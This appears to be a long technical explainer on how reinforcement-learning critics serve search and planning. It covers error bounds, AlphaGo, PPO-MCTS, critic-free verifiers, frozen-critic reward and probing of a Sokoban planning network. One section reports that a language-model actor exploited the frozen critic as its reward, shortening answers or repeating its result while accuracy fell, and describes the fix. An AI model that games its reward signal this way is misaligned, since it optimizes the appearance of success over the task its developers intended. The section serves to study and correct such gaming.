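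The habit view better describes a standard PPO agent, while Byrnes's view fits an agent whose designers gave it a planner. The unsettled case is an actor that has learned to search internally through standard training alone. Removing the critic's head wouldn't reveal such a search, because the actor might have its own copy of the evaluation. Researchers would have to find that evaluation in the actor's layers, change its score for a predicted outcome and observe whether the agent chooses a different plan.

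## What a search needs from its evaluator

A planner that uses a critic needs the critic's values to rank its options correctly. Critic training has a slightly different aim, a small average error on the states the actor visits. An exact critic is enough for correct ranking if the planner's model of the world is also correct.

### When accurate prediction is enough

At the commuter's junction, the state value of −27 is a weighted average of −30 for the motorway and −20 for the back road, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. Therefore, taking the back road tonight and returning to old habits afterwards is at least as good as keeping the old habits throughout.

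The policy improvement theorem, which dates from 1960, extends this to every state. Let a new policy π′ choose the action that maximizes

E[r + γV^π(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Then π′ has at least as high a value as π in every state, and a higher value in some state unless π was already optimal. Rawat proves this by applying the improvement repeatedly. One greedy choice followed by π is no worse than π, two greedy choices followed by π are no worse than one, and so on until every choice is greedy. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that searching several steps ahead with an exact V^π never does worse than π either.

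A state-value critic needs a model to rank the roads, because its output of −27 describes only the junction. An action-value critic can rank them without one, but it has to learn a value for every action.

### How much an approximate critic can cost

Let ε be the critic's largest error in any state relative to V*, the value of the best policy. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that one-step greedy choice loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. The critic may underrate the outcome of the best action by ε and overrate that of another by ε, so the greedy choice can be worse by 2γε. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to 2γε/(1 − γ). For an action-value critic, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ) because its error applies to the present choice and is not discounted.

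Looking H steps ahead reduces the critic's influence. Efroni and colleagues show that this is equivalent to looking one step ahead using values improved by H − 1 rounds of exact calculation. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so the limit becomes 2γᴴε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.8 for one step, about 1.18 for five and 0.24 for twenty.

These limits assume that the model is exact, that the search finds the highest-scoring plan, and that ε holds in every state, including states the critic never trained on. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a limit that allows for model and planner errors. Looking further ahead reduces the contribution of the critic's errors to that limit, but not the contribution of the model's errors.

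The guarantee can also be weak in practice. With no discount, as is usual for language models, the formula gives no limit on the loss. If ε is 0.05, ten choices that each lower the chance of success by 2ε could turn certain success into certain failure. Singh and Yee warn that discounting can also hide failure. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, a policy that never reaches the goal loses less than 0.01 in discounted reward.

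### Lookahead as a Newton step

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) gives a more optimistic account based on Newton's method for solving equations. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the equation for that line to get the next guess.

The Bellman equation for the best policy sets each state's value equal to the best available sum of next reward and discounted next value. For any fixed policy, the right-hand side is a straight-line function of the values. Choosing the best action in every state produces a curve made of pieces of these lines. One-step lookahead selects the line that touches the curve at the critic's estimate, and the true value of the resulting policy is the solution when that line replaces the curve. One-step lookahead therefore has the same effect as one Newton step on the equation, starting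 from the critic's estimate.

A small control problem of the kind Bertsekas uses shows how strong the effect can be. A trolley is at distance x from a mark. Each push u moves it to x + u and adds x² + u² to the total cost. The lowest possible total cost is about 1.618x². The table shows the true total cost of acting on different critics.

| Critic's estimate of total cost | One-step lookahead | Two-step lookahead |
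|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1.667x² |
| x² | 1.667x² | 1.619x² |
| 2x² | 1.625x² | 1.618x² |

A critic's estimate of 2x² is 24% too high, but one-step lookahead with it gives a policy only 0.4% worse than the best. Near the solution, halving the critic's error cuts the policy's loss to about a quarter. For such problems, *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (2022) derives a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the error. This bound is tighter than the paper's alternative when the error is small.

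A bad enough estimate can still ruin the policy. If the critic outputs 0 everywhere, one-step lookahead never pushes the trolley, because pushing brings an immediate penalty and the critic predicts no penalty for staying away from the mark. Looking two steps ahead fixes this. The improvement is also less smooth when there are only a few actions. At the commuter's junction, a critic's error has no effect until it is large enough to reverse how the roads rank.

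Bertsekas concludes that lookahead during play matters more than earlier training. His main example is AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go that plays much better with search than with its trained network alone. But the rules of chess provide an exact model of the game, and in the Newton argument, as in Singh and Yee's limit, the critic's error is the difference between its estimates and the best policy's value.

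### The critic values the current policy

An ordinary critic learns the value of the current policy, so even an exact critic can be far from V*. Suppose both roads begin with a 5-minute stretch. From the motorway slip road, the rest of the drive takes 18 minutes. From the bridge on the back road, it takes the commuter 25 minutes, but only because the commuter always misses a shortcut that would reduce it to 10. One-step lookahead with the exact V^π gives −30 for the back road and −23 for the motorway, so it chooses the motorway. A search that also compared the options at the bridge would find the best choice, which is the back road with the shortcut, at −15.

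Engineers can instead retrain the critic on the policy the search produces, then search again. If each round leaves errors of up to ε, the limit on the final loss rises to 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 18 instead of 1.8 in the earlier example. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) shows that some tasks reach this limit.

Efroni and colleagues proved that combining multi-step search with ordinary bootstrapped targets can move the values away from V*. They solve this by building the targets from the improved values that the search has already computed for the next states.

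### States that only the search reaches

A search evaluates actions that the actor would rarely take, and these lead to states where the critic had little training. In *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021), Hallak, Dalal and colleagues measured the consequences in Atari games. They added a search to trained Rainbow agents, which learn action values without a separate actor. The search used the game emulator as its model, so it predicted future states and rewards exactly, but it often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play.

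In one scene from Breakout, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. The agent's action values for the current state correctly favored left, but a one-step search chose right because the network assigned higher values to the states that followed the other moves. The trained agent had seldom made those moves in such situations, and its network overestimated the unfamiliar states they led to. Across whole games, the agent and its own one-step search agreed on only 18% of moves in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

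Further training can correct such errors if the agent visits the overrated states, but a planner may avoid them. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines TD-MPC2, an algorithm for simulated robots in which a planner collects the data while the critic learns the value of a separate actor's policy. The actor would sometimes enter overrated states that the planner avoids, so the critic never gets the data it needs to correct its estimates. The critic overestimated the actor's returns by 15% on a simple standing task and by 2,159% on a running task with a 61-dimensional humanoid. Keeping the actor's policy close to the planner's actions improved performance, especially on the humanoid tasks.

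### Selection favors overestimates

Even a critic whose errors average zero looks too optimistic after a search, for the same reason that the higher of two noisy values misled the actors in DDPG. Suppose 16 options are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chance that all 16 errors are below σ is 0.84¹⁶, or about 6%, so the winner nearly always looks better than it is by at least σ. Its average error is

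σ ∫ 16x φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁵ dx ≈ 1.77σ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The average is 1.03σ for 4 options and 2.51σ for 100.

If one option is truly better than the rest by Δ, it has to beat the luckiest of the others. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate that the luckiest wrong option catches up, on average, once the number of options reaches

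1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This gives about 8 options when Δ is 2σ and 91 when it is 3σ. The formula's estimate is conservative, since an exact calculation for 2σ gives nearly 30.

Dalal and colleagues expect search to do harm beyond this point, but their assumptions don't imply that. Search does harm only if the errors favor bad options. If the errors are all independent and equally large, a better option is always more likely than a worse one to get the highest score, so choosing by score is still better than choosing at random.

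The critic can make such errors in unfamiliar states. Suppose the actor's usual action is worth 1 and the critic values it exactly, while the alternatives are worth 0 and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The search makes the wrong choice 16% of the time with one alternative and 93% of the time with 15, although the actor alone would have chosen correctly. To correct for this extra optimism, Hallak and colleagues subtracted an estimate of it from the values the search assigned to actions the trained agent wouldn't take. In several Atari games, search with this correction more than doubled the agents' original game scores.

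### Ranking across problems and within one

A search compares options within a single problem, but most measures of a critic's accuracy pool many problems. The table shows how two invented critics score two continuations of an easy problem and two of a hard one. The last column gives the share of variation in the true chances of success that each critic explains.

| | Easy: better | Easy: worse | Hard: better | Hard: worse | Variation explained |
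|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Critic A | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Critic B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2% |

Critic A is far more accurate, but a search that used it would choose the worse continuation both times. A search that used Critic B would always choose the better one, even though Critic B can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

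Critic A would have the lower squared error in training, because 98% of the variation here is between the two problems. Real critics can resemble Critic A. In the VinePPO experiments, PPO's critic ranked next steps poorly despite its high explained variance. Telling easy problems from hard ones is useful in a baseline, but it doesn't help a search, which only compares options within the same problem.

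### Searching harder against learned evaluators

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this kind of search with two 7-billion-parameter models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. One of their evaluators predicted the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, as a language model's critic does. At each step, the search kept the highest-scoring partial solutions and extended them. They compared this search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many independent solutions.

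The search did better than repeated sampling with one final solution per problem. On competition mathematics, repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. For one of the models, the gap at 32 solutions was 3 points on the easiest problems and 24 on the hardest. It grew to 33 points when training had left out the hardest level.

Yu and colleagues also examined the failed searches in a version that generated 64 candidates at each step and kept eight. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the candidates at some step included a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the evaluator ranked every such candidate below eight others for the same problem, so the search dropped them.

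The test counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was correct. This favors repeated sampling, which keeps its solutions varied but doesn't identify the correct one.

Dalal and colleagues instead scored a single final answer, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Their search kept k partial solutions and compared k² candidates at each step. The table shows accuracy without search and with k = 4 for two evaluators. These are perplexity, which measures how predictable the model's text is under its own probabilities, and a process reward model, which is a network trained to score each step for correctness.

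| Model | Perplexity: no search, k = 4 | Process reward model: no search, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3%, 71.4% | 71.7%, 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7%, 54.3% | 59.2%, 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4%, 38.5% | 42.3%, 51.2% |

Search helped when it used the trained evaluator, and accuracy was highest at the widest setting tested. The losses with perplexity are less certain. Both are smaller than twice their standard error, so they are better evidence that search didn't help than that it did harm.

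The harm is clearer in image generators. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that searching too long for images that a classifier scores highly made a separate measure of image quality suddenly worse. Searching for a high aesthetic score also made the images match their prompts less well.

Some failures of search are unrelated to the evaluator. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that standard Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial answers, solved fewer problems than independent sampling for the same amount of generated text. A tree that branched where the model was most uncertain did better than both, so part of the problem was how the standard search divided that text among branches.

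Better checking can also keep a larger search useful. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), the gains were largest when the number of candidate answers and the effort spent verifying them grew together. Gemini 1.5 Pro's final choice became more accurate as the number of candidates increased, even among questions for which it had produced at least one correct answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), finds that tree search works best where a reliable check exists, such as running a program's tests. Such checks usually apply to finished answers, so a search that has to abandon bad plans early still depends on a learned evaluator to rank unfinished plans.

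## Trained critics reused in search and as rewards

Engineers have several times built a search around an evaluator that had learned only to predict outcomes. The best-known case is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

### AlphaGo's value network

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every line to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained three networks, one after another.

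1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players.
2. A copy of it played against its own earlier versions, and REINFORCE made the winners' moves more probable. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. A value network learned to predict who wins when the improved policy plays both sides.

The value network learned by regression on final game results, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It chose no moves during training, and the policy whose results it was learning to predict no longer changed.

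When DeepMind trained a network on every position of complete human Go games, it memorized results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained on one position from each of more than 30 million self-play games, and the error was 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

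In each of these games, the human-like policy played up to a random point, the program made one completely random legal move, and the improved policy finished the game. The position after the random move became the training example. DeepMind did this to make the data more varied. It probably also suited the search, which has to judge positions that follow bad moves.

AlphaGo's search runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + u(s,a). Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and u(s,a) is a bonus proportional to P(s,a)/(1 + N(s,a)), where P is the human-like policy's probability for the move and N is the number of visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and a fast but weak policy also plays the game out from there. AlphaGo averages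 the score and the game's result, and uses this average to update Q for every move on the path. After all the simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

DeepMind measured what each part contributed. On its rating scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with the value network | 2,177 |
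| Search with fast playouts | 2,416 |
| Search with both | 2,890 |

The strongest rival program was rated 1,929, so the value network alone was good enough to guide a winning search. Playouts alone did better, but adding the value network to them raised the rating by 474 points.

DeepMind first ran the training pipeline with no baseline for REINFORCE. On a second run, it used the same value network's predictions as the baseline, which Silver and colleagues report gave a small performance boost.

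AlphaGo's value network only evaluated positions. The rules of Go provided an exact model, and engineers wrote the tree search and its selection rule. In TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, the value network did choose moves during training, because the program played whichever move led to the position with the best predicted result.

### Searching text with a leftover critic

DeepMind trained its value network for use in AlphaGo. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) instead reused the critics that developers usually discard after ordinary PPO training of language models. Such a critic already scores unfinished text and predicts the returns of the same actor that will write the rest.

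Their method, PPO-MCTS, builds a tree of possible continuations before it writes each token. One simulation has four steps.

1. Select. Starting from the text so far, the search repeatedly follows the token with the highest Q(s,a) + c π(a|s) √N(s)/(1 + N(s′)) until it reaches a text it has not yet evaluated. Here c is a constant, and N counts the visits to the text s and to s′, the text with the new token added.
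2. Expand. The actor proposes its k most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluate. The PPO critic scores the text. No playout follows.
4. Back up. Along the path, each token's Q becomes its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the text it leads to. Each text's average value becomes the visit-weighted average of its tokens' Q values.

After 10 to 50 simulations, depending on the task, the method chooses a token according to visit counts. It needs no learned model of the world because adding a token to the text gives the next state exactly.

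The critic did not work well in a standard tree search, which gives every untried action a starting value of 0. That is neutral in Go, where results run from −1 to +1, but values from PPO can be in the tens. Suppose c is 8 and the search has visited a text 25 times. One token has a probability of 0.5, 24 visits and a Q of 12, so its total is 12 plus a bonus of 0.8, or 12.8. An untried token with a probability of 0.2 has a bonus of 8, but with a starting Q of 0 its total is also 8, so the search picks the first token again.

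PPO-MCTS starts each untried token at the critic's value for the parent text. If that value is 12, the untried token's total is 20 and the search tries it next. Liu and colleagues found that without this starting value, the best success rate at producing positive text fell from 86.7% to 79.7%, even after they tried several values of c.

The table compares the same actors with and without the search.

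| Task and measure | PPO actor alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative prompt positively: success rate | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Continue a positive prompt negatively: success rate | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Avoid toxic text: average toxicity of the worst of 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Write helpful background facts: accuracy of a question-answering model | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Chat helpfully and harmlessly: reward-model score | 1.72 | 1.75 |

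The sentiment gains of 34 and 26 points are large, and human judges confirmed them. For positive text, the judges preferred the searched version's sentiment in 49% of comparisons and the plain version's in 27%. But when the target was negative, they more often found the plain version fluent and on topic. The improvements on the last two tasks were small. The sentiment and toxicity tests used GPT-2 large, a small, old model, and continuations of at most 20 tokens.

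Using the same critic to choose among finished texts did not help. When the actor wrote 50 continuations and the critic picked one, the success rates were 51.5% and 65.6%, about the same as with no selection. A likely reason is that PPO trains the critic on the text before each token, not on the finished text. When the reward model picked instead, the success rate on the positive task was 72.2%.

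Both the critic and the tree search improved the success rate. Guiding the tree search with the reward model instead of the critic lowered the rate to 81.0%. Choosing each token by the critic's scores without a tree lowered it to 62.5% and made the text less fluent.

Longer training was a stronger alternative to search. The original positive-sentiment actor had trained for 100 steps. With 500 steps, it succeeded 75.5% of the time without search, and with ten times the original training it reached 86.3%, almost the same as the search, though its text was less fluent. Searching with the 500-step actor raised success to 96.2%, so combining the two methods can work better than using either alone. With 50 simulations per token, the search needs up to about 100 times the computation of ordinary text generation, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. The search requires this extra computation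 for every text, while the extra training is done only once.

### A verifier for models without a critic

A model trained with GRPO has no critic to reuse. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLⱽ, a method that trains an evaluator on data that critic-free training already produces. The model is given a problem and one of its own solutions, is asked whether the solution is correct, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". Training adds a weighted term for this verification task to the usual reinforcement learning objective.

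At test time, the probability of "Yes" is the solution's score. In weighted voting, the model writes many solutions and adds up the scores for each final answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give the answer 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The totals are 0.6 for 12 and 1.7 for 15, so 15 wins the weighted vote, even though 12 would win a simple majority vote.

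With 512 solutions per problem on a set of 500 mathematics problems, RLⱽ was 4% more accurate than a critic-free method whose model judged its own solutions without being trained to verify them. It also needed up to 32 times less test-time computation for the same accuracy. On graduate-level physics questions, which were not part of training, the gain was more than 10%.

Adding a separate output head for the score, like the one in a shared-network critic, made the model worse at both solving and verifying. The two tasks could still compete in the Yes-or-No format. When the researchers gave verification more weight in GRPO, the verifier's accuracy rose from about 50% to 80%, but the accuracy of single solutions fell from about 54% to 35%. Another critic-free method, which uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline, avoided most of this loss.

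Sareen and colleagues also trained an ordinary PPO critic for comparison. It could rank finished solutions, but less well than RLⱽ. Averaging its outputs over the whole solution worked better than using only the last output. The critic's weaker ranking fits the weak selection results in the sentiment experiments.

RLⱽ shows that the labels for training an evaluator are available even when no critic is trained, though training the evaluator still requires an added objective. Its verifier evaluates complete solutions, so a search can't use it to abandon bad ones early.

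### What a frozen critic can rank

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) in *Unlocking the Critic*. RFPO freezes a PPO critic and uses it to train the actor further without checking any more answers. The critic supplies the reward for each answer, the baseline at each token and a forecast for answers cut off by the length limit.

RFPO reuses the critic in training and does no search. The actor writes eight answers to each problem, but RFPO doesn't select one as the output and uses the critic's scores only to update the actor's parameters.

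The critic was trained with 800 steps of PPO on mathematics problems, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With γ and λ both set to 1, its ideal output was the probability of success. Its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55.

The team measured how well the frozen critic ranked answers using AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Overall AUC compares answers across all problems, while within-problem AUC compares only attempts at the same problem. Across answers from ten versions of the actor, the critic's overall AUC was 0.960 and its within-problem AUC was 0.837. Ranking answers from shortest to longest would have given a within-problem AUC of only 0.583.

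To find out when this ability appears, the team cut off 1,024 answers at different lengths and compared the critic's scores with the eventual results.

| Tokens seen | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 |

At 256 tokens, the critic's scores separate easy problems from hard ones but are close to chance at predicting which attempt will succeed. Differences between problems account for 99.6% of the variation in these early scores. By 4,096 tokens, many answers are complete, but the critic ranks the unfinished ones just as well, with an AUC of 0.844 measured on only 30 problems.

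The early numbers could be low even if the critic is accurate. Two openings may have nearly the same chance of success, and then no critic could predict which attempt will do better. Either way, a search that used this critic to discard openings after 256 tokens would gain little.

### Stopping the actor from exploiting the critic

The critic also tended to give longer answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43 among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. This bias did little harm until the score became the reward. The actor could then raise its reward by shortening its answers, which is much easier than making them correct.

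In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average score rose to 0.70 above the true success rate, while accuracy on the validation problems fell by 17 points and later by 32.

The repair turns the critic's final score v into a reward of 1 or 0:

r̂ = 1 if v − b(ℓ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here b(ℓ) corrects for the answer's length ℓ, and τ is a fixed threshold. The team estimated both from 512 answers with known results, divided into ten groups by length. Suppose the correct answers in the shortest group score 0.10 above the average correct answer, and the wrong ones score 0.06 above the average wrong answer. The correction for that group is then the mean of these two differences, 0.08. Because the method compares answers with the same outcome, the corrected scores still reflect the real tendency of long answers to be wrong.

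The threshold, 0.5215, made the share of rewarded answers equal the share of correct ones. The resulting reward matched the true result for 93.4% of the sample. Raising a score further above the threshold adds no reward, so the actor has less to gain from exploiting any remaining bias.

The threshold and the length correction were both necessary. With only the threshold, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps. The outcome with only the length correction depended on the correction's strength, and at full strength answers grew by a third. The full-strength run briefly solved 29.2% of problems on the 2026 AIME, compared with a peak of 25.0% for PPO with true results, but then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point of 21.2%. Late in the run, answers contained their result 68 times on average, up from about twice at the start.

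With both parts in place, three runs of more than 300 steps stayed stable. Averaged over four benchmarks, the shared starting point scored 40.0%, an RFPO actor scored 41.1% after 300 steps, and PPO with true results scored 41.8%. The two methods were close, but true results added only 1.8 points, so this is a weak test of how well the critic can replace them.

As the actor changed, the frozen critic kept ranking answers about as well as before, but the threshold became too lenient. The share of answers rewarded exceeded the share that were correct by at most 1 percentage point at first, and by about 5 points by step 300. Li and colleagues found that using true results for a random half of the answers reduced this drift.

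Freezing the critic reduced the computation for 300 steps from 388 to 281 processor hours. Training the critic had taken about 900 hours and 563,200 graded answers, although the same training also produced the starting actor. The method is therefore "reward-free" only in its last stage.

The savings could matter most when answers are long, because RFPO can reward an answer before it is complete. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the training answers were unfinished. After the team refitted the length correction and the threshold, RFPO averaged 47.6% on validation problems, versus 46.6% for PPO under the same limit. A limit of 1,024 tokens was too short. Fewer than 1% of answers finished, and only 21% of those the critic scored above the original threshold were correct. Training under that limit, with the raw score as reward, lowered validation accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

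### Planning with a learned terminal value

In robot control, some systems train a critic for a planner from the start. One such system, TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), learned 104 simulated control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Its planner looks a few steps ahead and uses the critic to estimate the return from later steps.

The system first converts an observation into a list of numbers z. A learned model predicts the next z and the reward for each possible action. The planner generates many sequences of H actions, some from the actor and some at random, and gives each one the score

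r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴQ̂(z_H, π(z_H))

The r̂ terms are predicted rewards, and the last term is the critic's value for the predicted final state if the actor chooses the next action. The planner draws more samples near the best sequences, takes the first action and then plans again.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the training as a combination of three losses, for predicting rewards, values and the next z. The last loss pushes the predicted z towards the one the system computes from the next real observation. This gives imagined and real states the same form, so one critic can score both. PPO-MCTS needed no such loss because its states were text.

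*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle planner that uses the critic's learned value at every point along a candidate path, not just at the end. This value takes the place of a separately learned reward model.

Even with a shared representation, the critic's values can be wrong for the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that TD-MPC2's critic learns the value of its actor, which performs much worse than the planner on hard tasks. The planner therefore scores each plan as if the weaker actor would take over at the end.

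*Dream-MPC* (2026) tested this kind of critic on a simulated running dog, using episodes from a much stronger policy. A critic trained without planning gave the good episodes values that were far too low and nearly identical. Some underestimation is expected because the critic's own actor might do badly even from a good state, but a planner can't use nearly equal values to tell a good state from a better one. A critic trained with the planner choosing the actions made much smaller errors and was fairly accurate for episodes with lower returns.

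This result comes from only one task, but it suggests that a critic becomes more useful to a planner when it is trained on data the planner collected. The overestimates reported in *TD-M(PC)²* show that training on such data doesn't correct every error.

TD-MPC2 has several critics and scores the end of a plan with the average of two picked at random. The method in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lowers that score during planning when the critics' estimates disagree, which makes the planner less likely to choose a plan because of one critic's error.

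## Learned planning in Sokoban networks and the role of the critic

Engineers supplied the search procedures in AlphaGo, PPO-MCTS and TD-MPC2. The best-studied network that learned to plan without a built-in search procedure plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It learned through ordinary actor-critic training, and researchers have traced much of its planning to individual weights. The evidence so far suggests that its critic uses the plan to estimate value, but that the network doesn't use those estimates when planning.

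### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. Its memory consists of grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The version that most later work examines has three layers of 32 channels and runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer updates a square's numbers from those of nearby squares, using small sets of weights called kernels that are the same across the board. The memory carries over between moves,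 so a calculation can continue for many moves.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large ResNet, which has no memory, solved 96%. I2A, an agent built to simulate future moves with a learned model, solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. In one test, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to see whether more time to compute helped. It solved about 5% more of a set of medium-difficulty levels. We would expect this improvement from a planner, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

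### Where the critic's output goes

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC on 900,000 levels and released it. Like the original, it was trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that runs many copies of the agent at once and corrects for their slightly outdated policies.

After the last pass through the layers, the final channels feed into a layer of 256 units, which feeds both the actor's head and the critic's head. The value loss has a coefficient of 0.25 in the combined loss (Guez and colleagues used 0.5), and its gradient trains the recurrent layers as well as the critic's head.

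The critic's output doesn't return to the network's memory. In Guez and colleagues' equations, the next memory state depends only on the previous one and the new observation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes two heads that receive the network's output and send nothing back. The critic's prediction therefore can't change the plan during a game. It can influence planning only through training, by shaping the shared layers and by supplying the baseline for the actor's updates.

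### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, to look for plans. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen.

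Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in all four directions. A probe that received the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

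The network represents its plan as a map rather than a list of moves. Probes that predicted the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board.

A network might store this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the stored plan. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

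| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Changing the plan could also improve play. In a third set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing the box onto the target too early blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels by default but most of them with extra computation time. Writing the missing part of the plan into its memory also let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

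Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan sent a box in a chosen new direction 49.3% of the time, and in at least one of the three possible new directions 82.5% of the time. Changes that would trap a box tended to fail, so the network seems to check planned moves in some way.

### What the network does with extra time

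Giving the agent six thinking steps, during which it sees the same board and can't move, raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Its stored plan became longer and more accurate during these steps. In levels that the agent solved only with the thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

The agent also learned to sometimes walk in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. At the start of these cycles, the plan's F1 score averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The plan then grew by 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 outside cycles. Forcing the agent to think for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles, which suggests that most of them give it more time to plan.

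These abilities appeared early. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from thinking steps developed within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes decoded more accurately also gained more from extra thinking time.

### The missing value for each plan

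An agent can follow a plan without using search. Search would also require values for competing plans, which can be complete or partial under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. The researchers had found the plan, so they looked for the values.

The researchers trained probes to predict the critic's output from the channels. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer, while one that read a single square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network gave each path its own value, the single-square probe might have shown different values along different paths, but they saw no such pattern.

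Another probe received only each channel's average over the board, and it still explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation. The critic's output therefore depends very little on where things are. The researchers think the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that almost fully determines the value.

The rewards make this plausible. The agent gets 1 for each box it places and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. With four boxes left and 30 moves to go, the undiscounted return is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, and with 50 moves to go it is 9. Discounting strengthens the effect. At the γ of 0.97 used in training, the finishing bonus is worth about 4.1 from 30 moves away and 2.2 from 50.

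Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The number of thinking steps DRC needed for a level also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

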